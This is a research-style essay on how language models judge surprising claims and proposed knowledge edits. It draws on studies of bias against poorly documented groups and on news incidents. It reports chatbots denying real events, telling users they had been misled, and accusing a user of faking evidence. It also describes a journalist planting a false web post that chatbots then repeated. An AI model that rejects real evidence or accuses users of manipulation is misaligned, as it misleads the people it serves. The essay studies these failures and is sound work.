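Suppose that specialists give a claimed refutation a 1% chance of being right, that half of all correct proofs get a machine-checked version, and that one wrong proof in 1,000 appears to get one. If a machine-checked version of the refutation is then reported, the likelihood ratio is 500, which raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A screen that scored only the claim would leave the probability at 1%. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones would give a large ratio, because a wrong proof can hardly ever pass a machine check.

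Some wrong proofs could appear to pass because people can mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the program verifies a different theorem from the one they meant, as Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Checking the statement is much easier than checking the whole proof. Szeider checked the statement of OpenAI's result and found that the Lean version is correct, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. If such a check catches nine mistranslations in ten, the odds in the example rise to about 50 to 1.

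Requiring a machine-checked proof for every mathematical edit would create false rejections of its own. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short, well-known proof that is hard to formalize because it relies on a computer being able to carry out some simple operations on strings of bits quickly, a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier account. Older theorems that nobody has formalized would also fail the requirement, so a developer would do better to treat a checked proof as sufficient but not necessary for accepting a surprising theorem.

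A program can check a formal proof, but it can't confirm most revisions to medical and scientific knowledge, such as the claim that probiotics protect premature babies. The evidence for a new guideline depends on trials that may later turn out to be flawed. A developer can still check that the organization named in the edit issued the guideline and that the edit states it correctly. These checks don't establish that the advice is right, but their results, like a proof checker's, don't depend on what the model expected.

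## Audits of facts about minority groups

A language model's predictions about a group depend on how much people have written about the group and who wrote it. If little text exists, the model may make these predictions with low confidence. If outsiders wrote most of the text, the model may have learned their assumptions. A plausibility screen might then refuse true claims about the group and accept stereotypes. No published study seems to have tested this hypothesis directly by comparing how often a screen would refuse matched true claims about well-documented and poorly documented groups.

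Scarce text and slanted text should cause different errors. Suppose a model has no information about a district's politics and gives forty candidates the same probability of being its new governor. As in the earlier lottery example, a fixed cut-off either rejects all forty names, including the true one, or accepts them all. The screen is therefore useless for that district, but scarcity doesn't bias it towards falsehood. Slanted text is worse because the model then gives a stereotype a higher probability than the truth, so lowering the cut-off accepts the stereotype before the truth.

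### What models know about different countries

Language models' knowledge of recent events varies greatly by country. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) collected notable events since 2015 from Wikipedia's yearly pages for 22 countries and the world as a whole. They had a language model write questions from the news reports those pages cited, then tested nine models on the questions. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 countries than for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. When they counted only events before 2023, which all the models' training data covered, nine countries still had gaps of 20 points or more.

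Accuracy correlated much more strongly with a country's GDP (rank correlation 0.73) than with its population (0.15). In 10 of 16 countries, asking in the local language changed accuracy by less than three points on average, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea).

Some of these estimates are rough. For example, the benchmark has only 31 English questions about Congolese events before 2023. It also covers only events that Wikipedia editors listed, so it probably misses much of what models don't know about poorly documented places.

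Poor recall doesn't mean a model would rate the truth as implausible. A model that can't name a governor may readily accept the name when it reads it. In the tests of documents against beliefs, GPT-5.5 adopted false sentences more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones, even after it had given its own answer. A model that judges edits by reading them may therefore accept too many falsehoods about poorly documented groups, while using a fixed probability cut-off may lead to too many true edits being refused.

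### The kidney equation

Doctors have written a great deal about Black patients, but for two decades much of it relied on an assumption, since dropped by medical bodies, about the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The eGFR measures how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. Laboratories usually calculate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

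The first widely used equation, from 1999, included a term for race. As *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts, the justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, a notion it calls a misconception. A 2009 equation kept a race term. The 2021 equation, in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, uses only creatinine, age and sex. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, the two later equations are:

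2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a hypothetical Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL.

| Step | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 141 | 142 |
| Creatinine | × 0.539 | × 0.542 |
| Age | × 0.700 | × 0.733 |
| Race | × 1.159 | no adjustment |
| eGFR | 62 | 56 |

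An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so the change moves this man's estimate from just above that threshold to below it. For a non-Black man of the same age with the same blood test result, the estimate rises from 53 to 56.

A model could also learn only half of the revision. If it stopped adjusting for race but kept the 2009 equation, it would give 53 for the Black patient, an answer that neither official equation supports. The tests on clinical guidelines showed the same failure of incorporation.

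The new 2021 equation isn't more accurate for everyone. In a sample of 4,050 people whose kidney function doctors had measured directly, the 2009 equation overestimated it by a median of 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 for the rest. The 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6 for Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 for the rest. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), describes the bias from removing race as small and acceptable, and supports measuring a second substance, cystatin C, to reduce it. Part of the case for the change was that race is a social category, not a biological one.

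Whether the edit is true therefore depends on its wording. A developer can check the true statement "The recommended equation does not use race" against the National Kidney Foundation's page. "The new equation is more accurate for all patients" may sound just as plausible, but it is false.

### Race-based medicine in chatbots

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested whether chatbots' answers reflected this change and others. Between May and August 2023 they asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, and two physicians reviewed every answer. All four chatbots gave some race-based answers. When asked how to calculate eGFR, both OpenAI models sometimes used race and justified it with false claims about muscle mass, even when the question hadn't mentioned race. On lung capacity, the chatbots brought up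 race only when the question mentioned it. One GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people than for white people of the same age and size.

All the chatbots gave false information about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people, but all correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected some answers on sensitive subjects where misinformation is well known. If so, a screen that scores sentences by probability might not detect the correction, because such training mainly changes how a model answers questions.

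These results only partly support the hypothesis. Models repeat outdated medical advice of every kind, so the kidney answers, which use an official formula that has since changed, may reflect the age of the training text more than anything about race. The skin-thickness answers are better evidence because they repeat a myth. But Omiye and colleagues asked no matching questions about outdated advice unrelated to race, so the study can't show whether errors about race persist longer.

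Later models did better on some of the same questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports the results of putting them to two of Google's medical models. The newer one, Med-PaLM 2, gave appropriate answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, though reviewers still found some of the faults that Omiye's group had reported. Health equity experts tended to prefer Med-PaLM 2's answers, while physicians tended to prefer the older model's. Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so current models may answer differently.

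Reasoning models still associate some diseases too strongly with race. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compared 36,000 generated patient descriptions with US statistics for 18 conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44%, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%. The share of Black patients in the text a model generates freely is a nearly direct measure of its prior, so this is some of the best evidence that models can score stereotypes as plausible. DeepSeek-R1 also under-represented white patients by a median of 21%, so true claims about how often white people have these diseases might score too low.

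A distorted prior does not necessarily make a diagnosis less accurate once the model has the patient's details. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant differences by race in GPT-5's accuracy on text-only cases, and a total of four small differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 108 comparisons across the three models, chance alone would produce about five results that strong. This is reassuring about diagnosis, but a screen that scores a claim before seeing any evidence would rely on the prior.

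### Filters that already decide what models read

Developers don't seem to screen edits for plausibility yet. The closest thing in use is their filtering of web pages for pretraining, and researchers have audited whose text these filters remove.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web text whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten filters to pages from 10.3 million websites and used each site's "about" page to learn who ran it and where. For the test in the last two rows of the table, each filter was set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages.

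| Filter | Removed more often | Removed less often |
|---|---|---|
| List of "bad" words | African American English, 42%; Hispanic-aligned English, 32% | White-aligned English, 6.2%; other English, 7.2% |
| Rules about length, repetition and common words | Sites from Eastern Asia, 31%; Southern Asia, 30% | Sites from Northern Europe and Northern America, 26% |
| The same rules | Organisations, 28.3% | Individuals, 25.9% |
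| Resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | Home inspectors, 33%; realtors, 24% | All pages, 10% |
| Perplexity, using a simple model of Wikipedia | Women's fashion, 24%; online shops, 23% | All pages, 10% |

The word list had the most unequal effect. It was meant to remove offensive text, but only about 31% of a sample of the removed pages were in clusters of mostly sexual content. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. In small samples of removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

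Even so, the list accounts for little of these dialects' scarcity in C4. African American English makes up 0.07% of the final collection and, judging by the removal rates, would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the scarcity must come from earlier steps, from who publishes web pages, or from the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets and may do poorly on other text.

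Some differences in filter scores have little to do with disadvantage. Lucy and colleagues expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors, but nearly all of them favoured individuals, even within the same topic. They found no significant link between a country's GDP and its filter scores. A page's topic often affected its score more than its region did, especially for quality classifiers.

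Language filters still gave Asian sites the lowest scores after the researchers accounted for topic. One filter removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, but the filters also misjudged English text that contained unfamiliar names of people, places and products. A true edit about local politics in Ethiopia would contain many such names. The perplexity filter ranked topics much as a language filter did, with a correlation of 0.86, which suggests that a perplexity screen could have the same weakness. But the perplexity filter was a simple word-sequence model, and a modern language model would recognise many more names.

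In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) show that a text's quality score can be a poor guide to its truth. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The study's estimates imply that a school in a fully urban county, with median home values of $800,000 and degrees for 60% of adults, would score about 13 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar school in a fully rural county, with median home values of $100,000 and degrees for 15%. Topic could matter more, as an opinion piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

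The filter gave about the same scores to 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. It measures how closely a text resembles its reference texts, so it can discard a true report written in informal English and keep a false one written in newspaper prose. A plausibility screen would at least flag some false claims.

The filters also score text written by members of a group, whereas an edit screen scores claims about the group. A developer could rewrite every edit in the same plain English before scoring it, which would remove most of the penalty for dialect, but the unfamiliar names would remain. Filters may still affect edits indirectly, because a model is never trained on the pages they discard. A similar problem may exist for models that handle images. Lucy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which a filter for captioned images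 more often excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

### Side effects of the edits a model accepts

Refusing a true edit about a group does harm, but accepting one can also damage what the model says about other people. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, tested this with 3,516 edits to biographical facts, such as a person's gender, citizenship or field of work. They applied three methods of changing weights to GPT-J, a 2021 model, and one of them, MEMIT, to four versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

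Changing one fact about a person often damaged another. In the test of gender edits, GPT-J identified the subject's field of work correctly 24% of the time before any edit and 7% of the time after a MEMIT edit. After MEMIT changed the physicist Arthur Schawlow from male to female, the model described him as "a female cat". Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after edits. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the fault increased after the edit, gender edits scored 0.51 for sexism and citizenship edits scored 0.17 for xenophobia.

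Most of the gender edits relabeled men as women, and most of the citizenship edits gave Europeans citizenship of countries in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. These edits were largely false, so the study can't show whether a correction would do as much damage. Halevy and colleagues worry about transgender women, for whom a gender edit would be a correction.

The side effects on facts about other people were unequal, but minorities didn't always fare worst. With MEMIT, the most affected racial groups were Black, East Asian and Jewish people. Constrained finetuning, which limits how much training can change the weights, most damaged facts about people from North America and Europe, and in three of the models, confidence fell more for facts about men than for facts about women. A plausibility screen would not reliably prevent this damage, because a plausible edit can cause it. Developers would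 do better to test the model after each edit, with separate results for each group.

### Whether refusing a claim wrongs the speaker

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who the speaker is. One of her examples is the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a truthful Black defendant. The jury loses information and also harms Robinson by failing to treat him as someone who can know things.

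A plausibility screen doesn't fit this definition, at least in its simplest form. It scores only the content of a claim, so it would refuse a low-scoring claim whether it came from a village elder, a professor or a government. That impartiality is one of its advantages over a hearer who judges people by their accent or race.

Members of a poorly documented group will often be the ones correcting a model's mistakes about it, so a rule that ignores who is speaking could still refuse their true claims more often than other people's. This resembles what lawyers call indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. It also resembles prejudice in one respect, because Fricker describes prejudice as resisting evidence, and a fixed cut-off on a claim's prior probability ignores evidence by design.

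The screen would come closer to testimonial injustice if it scored claims in the speaker's own words and penalised their dialect, or if it lowered its trust in people who proposed implausible edits. Language models already lower their trust in a similar way. In the study of river forecasters in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, when an informant who had been right in 18 of 20 weeks credited a river spirit for the forecasts, the models gave that record less weight, even when judging natural explanations of other events. The forecasts were just as accurate either way, though someone might reasonably see belief in spirits as a sign of poor judgment. A screen that did the same could discount accurate witnesses from communities where people talk about spirits.

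### When a defamatory edit looks plausible

A screen might also protect minority groups, since some people will try to edit lies about them into a model. It should work best against outlandish accusations and myths that many writers have debunked. The chatbots in Omiye's study all rejected the claim about brain size, for example. But the screen adds least when a model already rejects the myth. The claim about skin thickness, which all the chatbots repeated, would be more likely to pass the screen.

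Defamation is most likely to look plausible when it matches a stereotype. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* tested the question-answering model UnifiedQA with 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Nothing in the questions indicated the answer, but the model tended to link Arabs with negative descriptions and Jewish people with positive ones. In C4, which was used to pretrain the model, 65.7% of the emotionally charged words near "Arab" were positive, compared with 73.2% near "Jewish". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. These results don't show that the text caused the model's bias, and UnifiedQA is now an old model.

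A cut-off can turn a small bias into a large difference in treatment. Suppose a model gives a 6% chance that a man from one group has a conviction for theft, and a 4% chance for an otherwise identical man from another group. With a 5% cut-off, the model would accept a false accusation against the first man and reject the same accusation against the second.

A model can also accept a false accusation because it is ordinary. The claim that a named immigrant was arrested after a fight last week contradicts nothing in the model's training data, especially if the person and the town are obscure. Developers could require independent evidence for any damaging claim about a person or group, however plausible it seems.

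## Chatbots faced with real and invented news

Reporters have caught chatbots denying real events and repeating invented ones. A denial resembles a credibility limit only if the chatbot had good evidence of the event and rejected it. There may be a simpler cause, such as the event happening after the model's training cutoff or the chatbot not using a search tool it had.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

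On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines, social media or talk of sanctions had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and blamed "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude searched the web and corrected itself. Gary Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot also got the story right.

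The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so the model had no record of the event, but it could have searched the web. On 5 January researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The center argues in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The more likely explanation is that ChatGPT searched on one day and not on the other. Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how the routing works.

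Other things besides the routing may have changed in those two days. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. There was also far more news coverage by 5 January. Either way, the original mistake looks like a failure to search, since nobody had shown ChatGPT an article to reject. Its only evidence was a question that presupposed the capture.

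A low prior could still have contributed if it led the chatbots to skip a search. For ChatGPT this is speculation, but Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so it may have answered from old data. If the surprising content triggered the flag, Perplexity had something close to a credibility limit on questions, which kept the model from seeing the evidence.

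The two chatbots also gave users a false explanation for a true report. CJR warns that such answers could persuade people that someone has manipulated them when nobody has.

### A model that rejected the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it insisted the year was 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results from 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model told him he was uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on its search tool. When he switched it on, the model confirmed the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

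This is the closest match to a credibility limit, because the model refused evidence it was shown. But it accepted similar evidence from its own search tool, which a user can't fake as easily as an image, whereas a fixed cut-off would have rejected that too. The model also found imaginary flaws in real pictures and treated them as proof of a trick, which a credibility limit doesn't do. In that respect it was more like the agents that learn to distrust their sources.

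Gemini 3's prior against the date was mistaken. People always use a model after its training data end, often for a year or more, so a model with data through 2024 should treat a later year as likely. A screen that relied on Gemini 3's prior might have refused true edits because they carried a 2025 date.

Even with search switched on, models sometimes treated current events as fiction. In February 2026 a user reported seeing this in Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results, which mentioned a second Trump term, as probable satire or an alternate reality. On another question it classed GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already released, as a fictional model. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted reasoning, so an auditor who checked only the answers would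 have missed the problem.

Users have guessed at several causes. One is training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take control of a model, often by making odd claims about its situation. Another is that training has made the model treat strange prompts as likely tests. Google may also have done too little to train the model to expect new events after its cutoff. The first explanation would fit the finding by Shapira and colleagues that warnings about users made models less receptive even to trustworthy sources.

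### The hot dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a post on his own website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. The post took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the claim as fact, though Claude was not.

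Germain also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. He described it in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, during which the host searched for the subject. Google's AI summary named two of his imaginary officers.

In these cases the chatbots had found evidence and given it far too much weight. A plausibility screen might not have helped, because the claims contradicted nothing that the models had learned. The source of the hot dog story should have counted against it, because Germain had an obvious interest in the result, like the witness in Price's argument who has bet on the lottery number he reports.

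Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title by publishing an article about a later contest, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. From this one failed attempt, Germain guesses that the main reason was that his own story had spread to the BBC's website and several blogs. The BBC article said the story was false, so if he is right, a debunking may have made the falsehood harder to displace. Companies use the same trick for profit. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study its maker had put online.

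### An extraordinary truth and an ordinary falsehood

ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture in January and repeated the hot dog story in February. A screen based on plausibility would tend to produce both mistakes, but another explanation fits the cases better.

| Case | Claim | Evidence the model had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, search off | True: the year is 2025 | Articles, images and search results from the user | Denied |
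| Gemini 3, search on | True: the year is 2025 | Its own search results | Accepted |
| ChatGPT, 3 January | True: the US captured Maduro | The user's question | Denied |
| ChatGPT, 5 January | True: the US captured Maduro | Its own search results | Accepted |
| ChatGPT and Google, February | False: Germain is the hot dog champion | A blog post found online | Accepted |

In all three cases where the models searched for themselves, they accepted what they found, whether it was extraordinary or ordinary, true or false. Models can also accept an extraordinary falsehood, as in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Claude resisted the hot dog story, which shows that models don't always accept what they find when they search, though nobody has established why it resisted.

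We can't tell from these incidents how often each mistake happens, because reporters write about chatbots' errors and rarely about their correct answers. A chatbot that answered ten million news questions a day and got one in 10,000 wrong would still make 1,000 errors a day for reporters to find. One that was wrong a hundred times as often would produce much the same headlines. Companies also fix the examples that become famous, so asking the same question later may reveal little about the original error rate.

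### Thirty-nine errors

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, collected errors more methodically. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. A single recorded error could involve several models. The charity did not publish how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the count.

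Most of the errors had little to do with whether a claim sounded likely. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video, such as an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called real. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. If the models couldn't open the links, they answered without access to the pictures.

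Nearly all the errors were false acceptances, but Full Fact was mainly checking false claims, so the models had few chances to deny a true one. They still did so a few times. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact check appeared. Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. It also attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but then said that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. Full Fact doesn't report whether Grok had just read an article that called him the mayor, so it may have been rejecting evidence or relying on outdated information.

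Google replied that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a channel for developers. It also said that the chatbot consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them on the Gemini website. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were available online.

### How often chatbots override what they find

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with search switched on. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked the chatbots multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC News reports in six languages. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers to the 2,100 questions, and 1,497 of those answers were wrong.

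Three language models sorted the errors by cause, and a majority vote decided most cases. In 38.8% of errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same subject that gave different details. In only 123 errors (8.2% of errors and about 1% of all answers), the chatbot had put its own reasoning or beliefs above the evidence it had retrieved.

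The 1% figure covers bad reasoning as well as disbelief, so the true rate of disbelief would be lower. But the test may also have made disbelief less likely, because most of the questions, like ClashEval's news questions, asked for details that are easy to believe, and the right answer was always among the options. Overrides made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the others. Because it made few errors, that is only about 1.3% of its answers.

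Suzgun and colleagues also altered a detail in some of the questions about US and Canadian news. One question was what share of a conservative policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the figure came from a different organisation. They gave four of the chatbots 100 such questions each.

| Chatbot | Right on ordinary questions | Accepted the false premise | Right on altered questions |
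|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 41% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 20% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 64% | 19% |

An attacker would choose plausible falsehoods like these, and the chatbots accepted them far more often than they overrode good evidence. ClashEval found the same imbalance in older models that had no search tool. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since the altered questions were designed to mislead and covered only four days of news in English. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at spotting false premises and also the most inclined to override evidence. The same wariness could explain both, but four chatbots are too few to establish a link.

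### Audits that contain no true stories

Most audits of chatbots and propaganda measure only how often the chatbots accept false claims. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, all with web access, on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries, for instance.

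This is encouraging, but a chatbot that denied every surprising story would have scored 100%. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, which directly challenged the premise and explained where the rumour came from, would earn full marks in such a test. Adding 15 surprising true stories would have shown whether the chatbots could tell true stories from false ones. NPR's test is the most recent of these tests of deployed chatbots, but companies have released stronger models since July.

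Earlier NewsGuard audits show why it matters how a test counts an answer that takes no side. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, as they began searching the web, they went from declining to answer 31% of questions to declining none. If they debunked the claim in all the remaining cases, debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots were both right and wrong more often because they declined fewer questions.

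In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Declining to answer is also the main reason for this gap. A chatbot that avoids a subject will presumably withhold the truth about it too.

### True and false news scored together

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on real and fake claims about the news. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, split almost equally between real, fake and ambiguous. People then checked the labels. Each model classified the claims twice, first using evidence from at least three days before the event, and then using evidence from up to three days after it.

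GPT-5.2 classified 47.6% of the claims correctly with only the earlier evidence and 77.3% with the later evidence. Guessing would score about 33%. The 47.6% score roughly measures how well plausibility alone separates true news from false.

GPT-5.2's low score before the event partly reflects good judgment. The early evidence was too thin to settle 84% of the claims, and the model often called them ambiguous. When Xu and colleagues changed the scoring to reward that caution, GPT-5.2 scored 80.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to label claims real or fake anyway, scored 23.7%. A screen that can only accept or refuse leaves no room for this kind of doubt unless its designer adds the option of waiting for more evidence.

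Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a plausibility screen on news in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used 40 true claims about events after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff and 240 false claims about the same events written by another model. GPT-4o-mini, role-playing various American adults, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, without searching. True claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25. Where the model reported having no factual basis for judging the false claims, the gap shrank to 0.28 points.

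A true claim outranked a false one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If the ratings for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that refuses 10% of the true claims would refuse only about 27% of the false ones. In the earlier example of 900 true edits and 100 false ones, this screen would lose 90 truths to block about 27 falsehoods. It would break even if accepting a falsehood were 3.3 times as harmful as losing a truth, compared with 1.5 times at the invented rates. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a current one might separate the claims better.

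Guo and colleagues improved the ratings by teaching the model common persuasion tactics, such as appeals to fear and authority, and reminding it that a persuasive claim can still be true. The average rating rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 2.63 for false ones. By the same estimate, a screen using these ratings would refuse about half of the false claims while rejecting as many true ones as before, and would break even at a ratio of about 1.8.

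The reminder was essential for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it learned about the tactics without the reminder, its average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating for false claims didn't fall.
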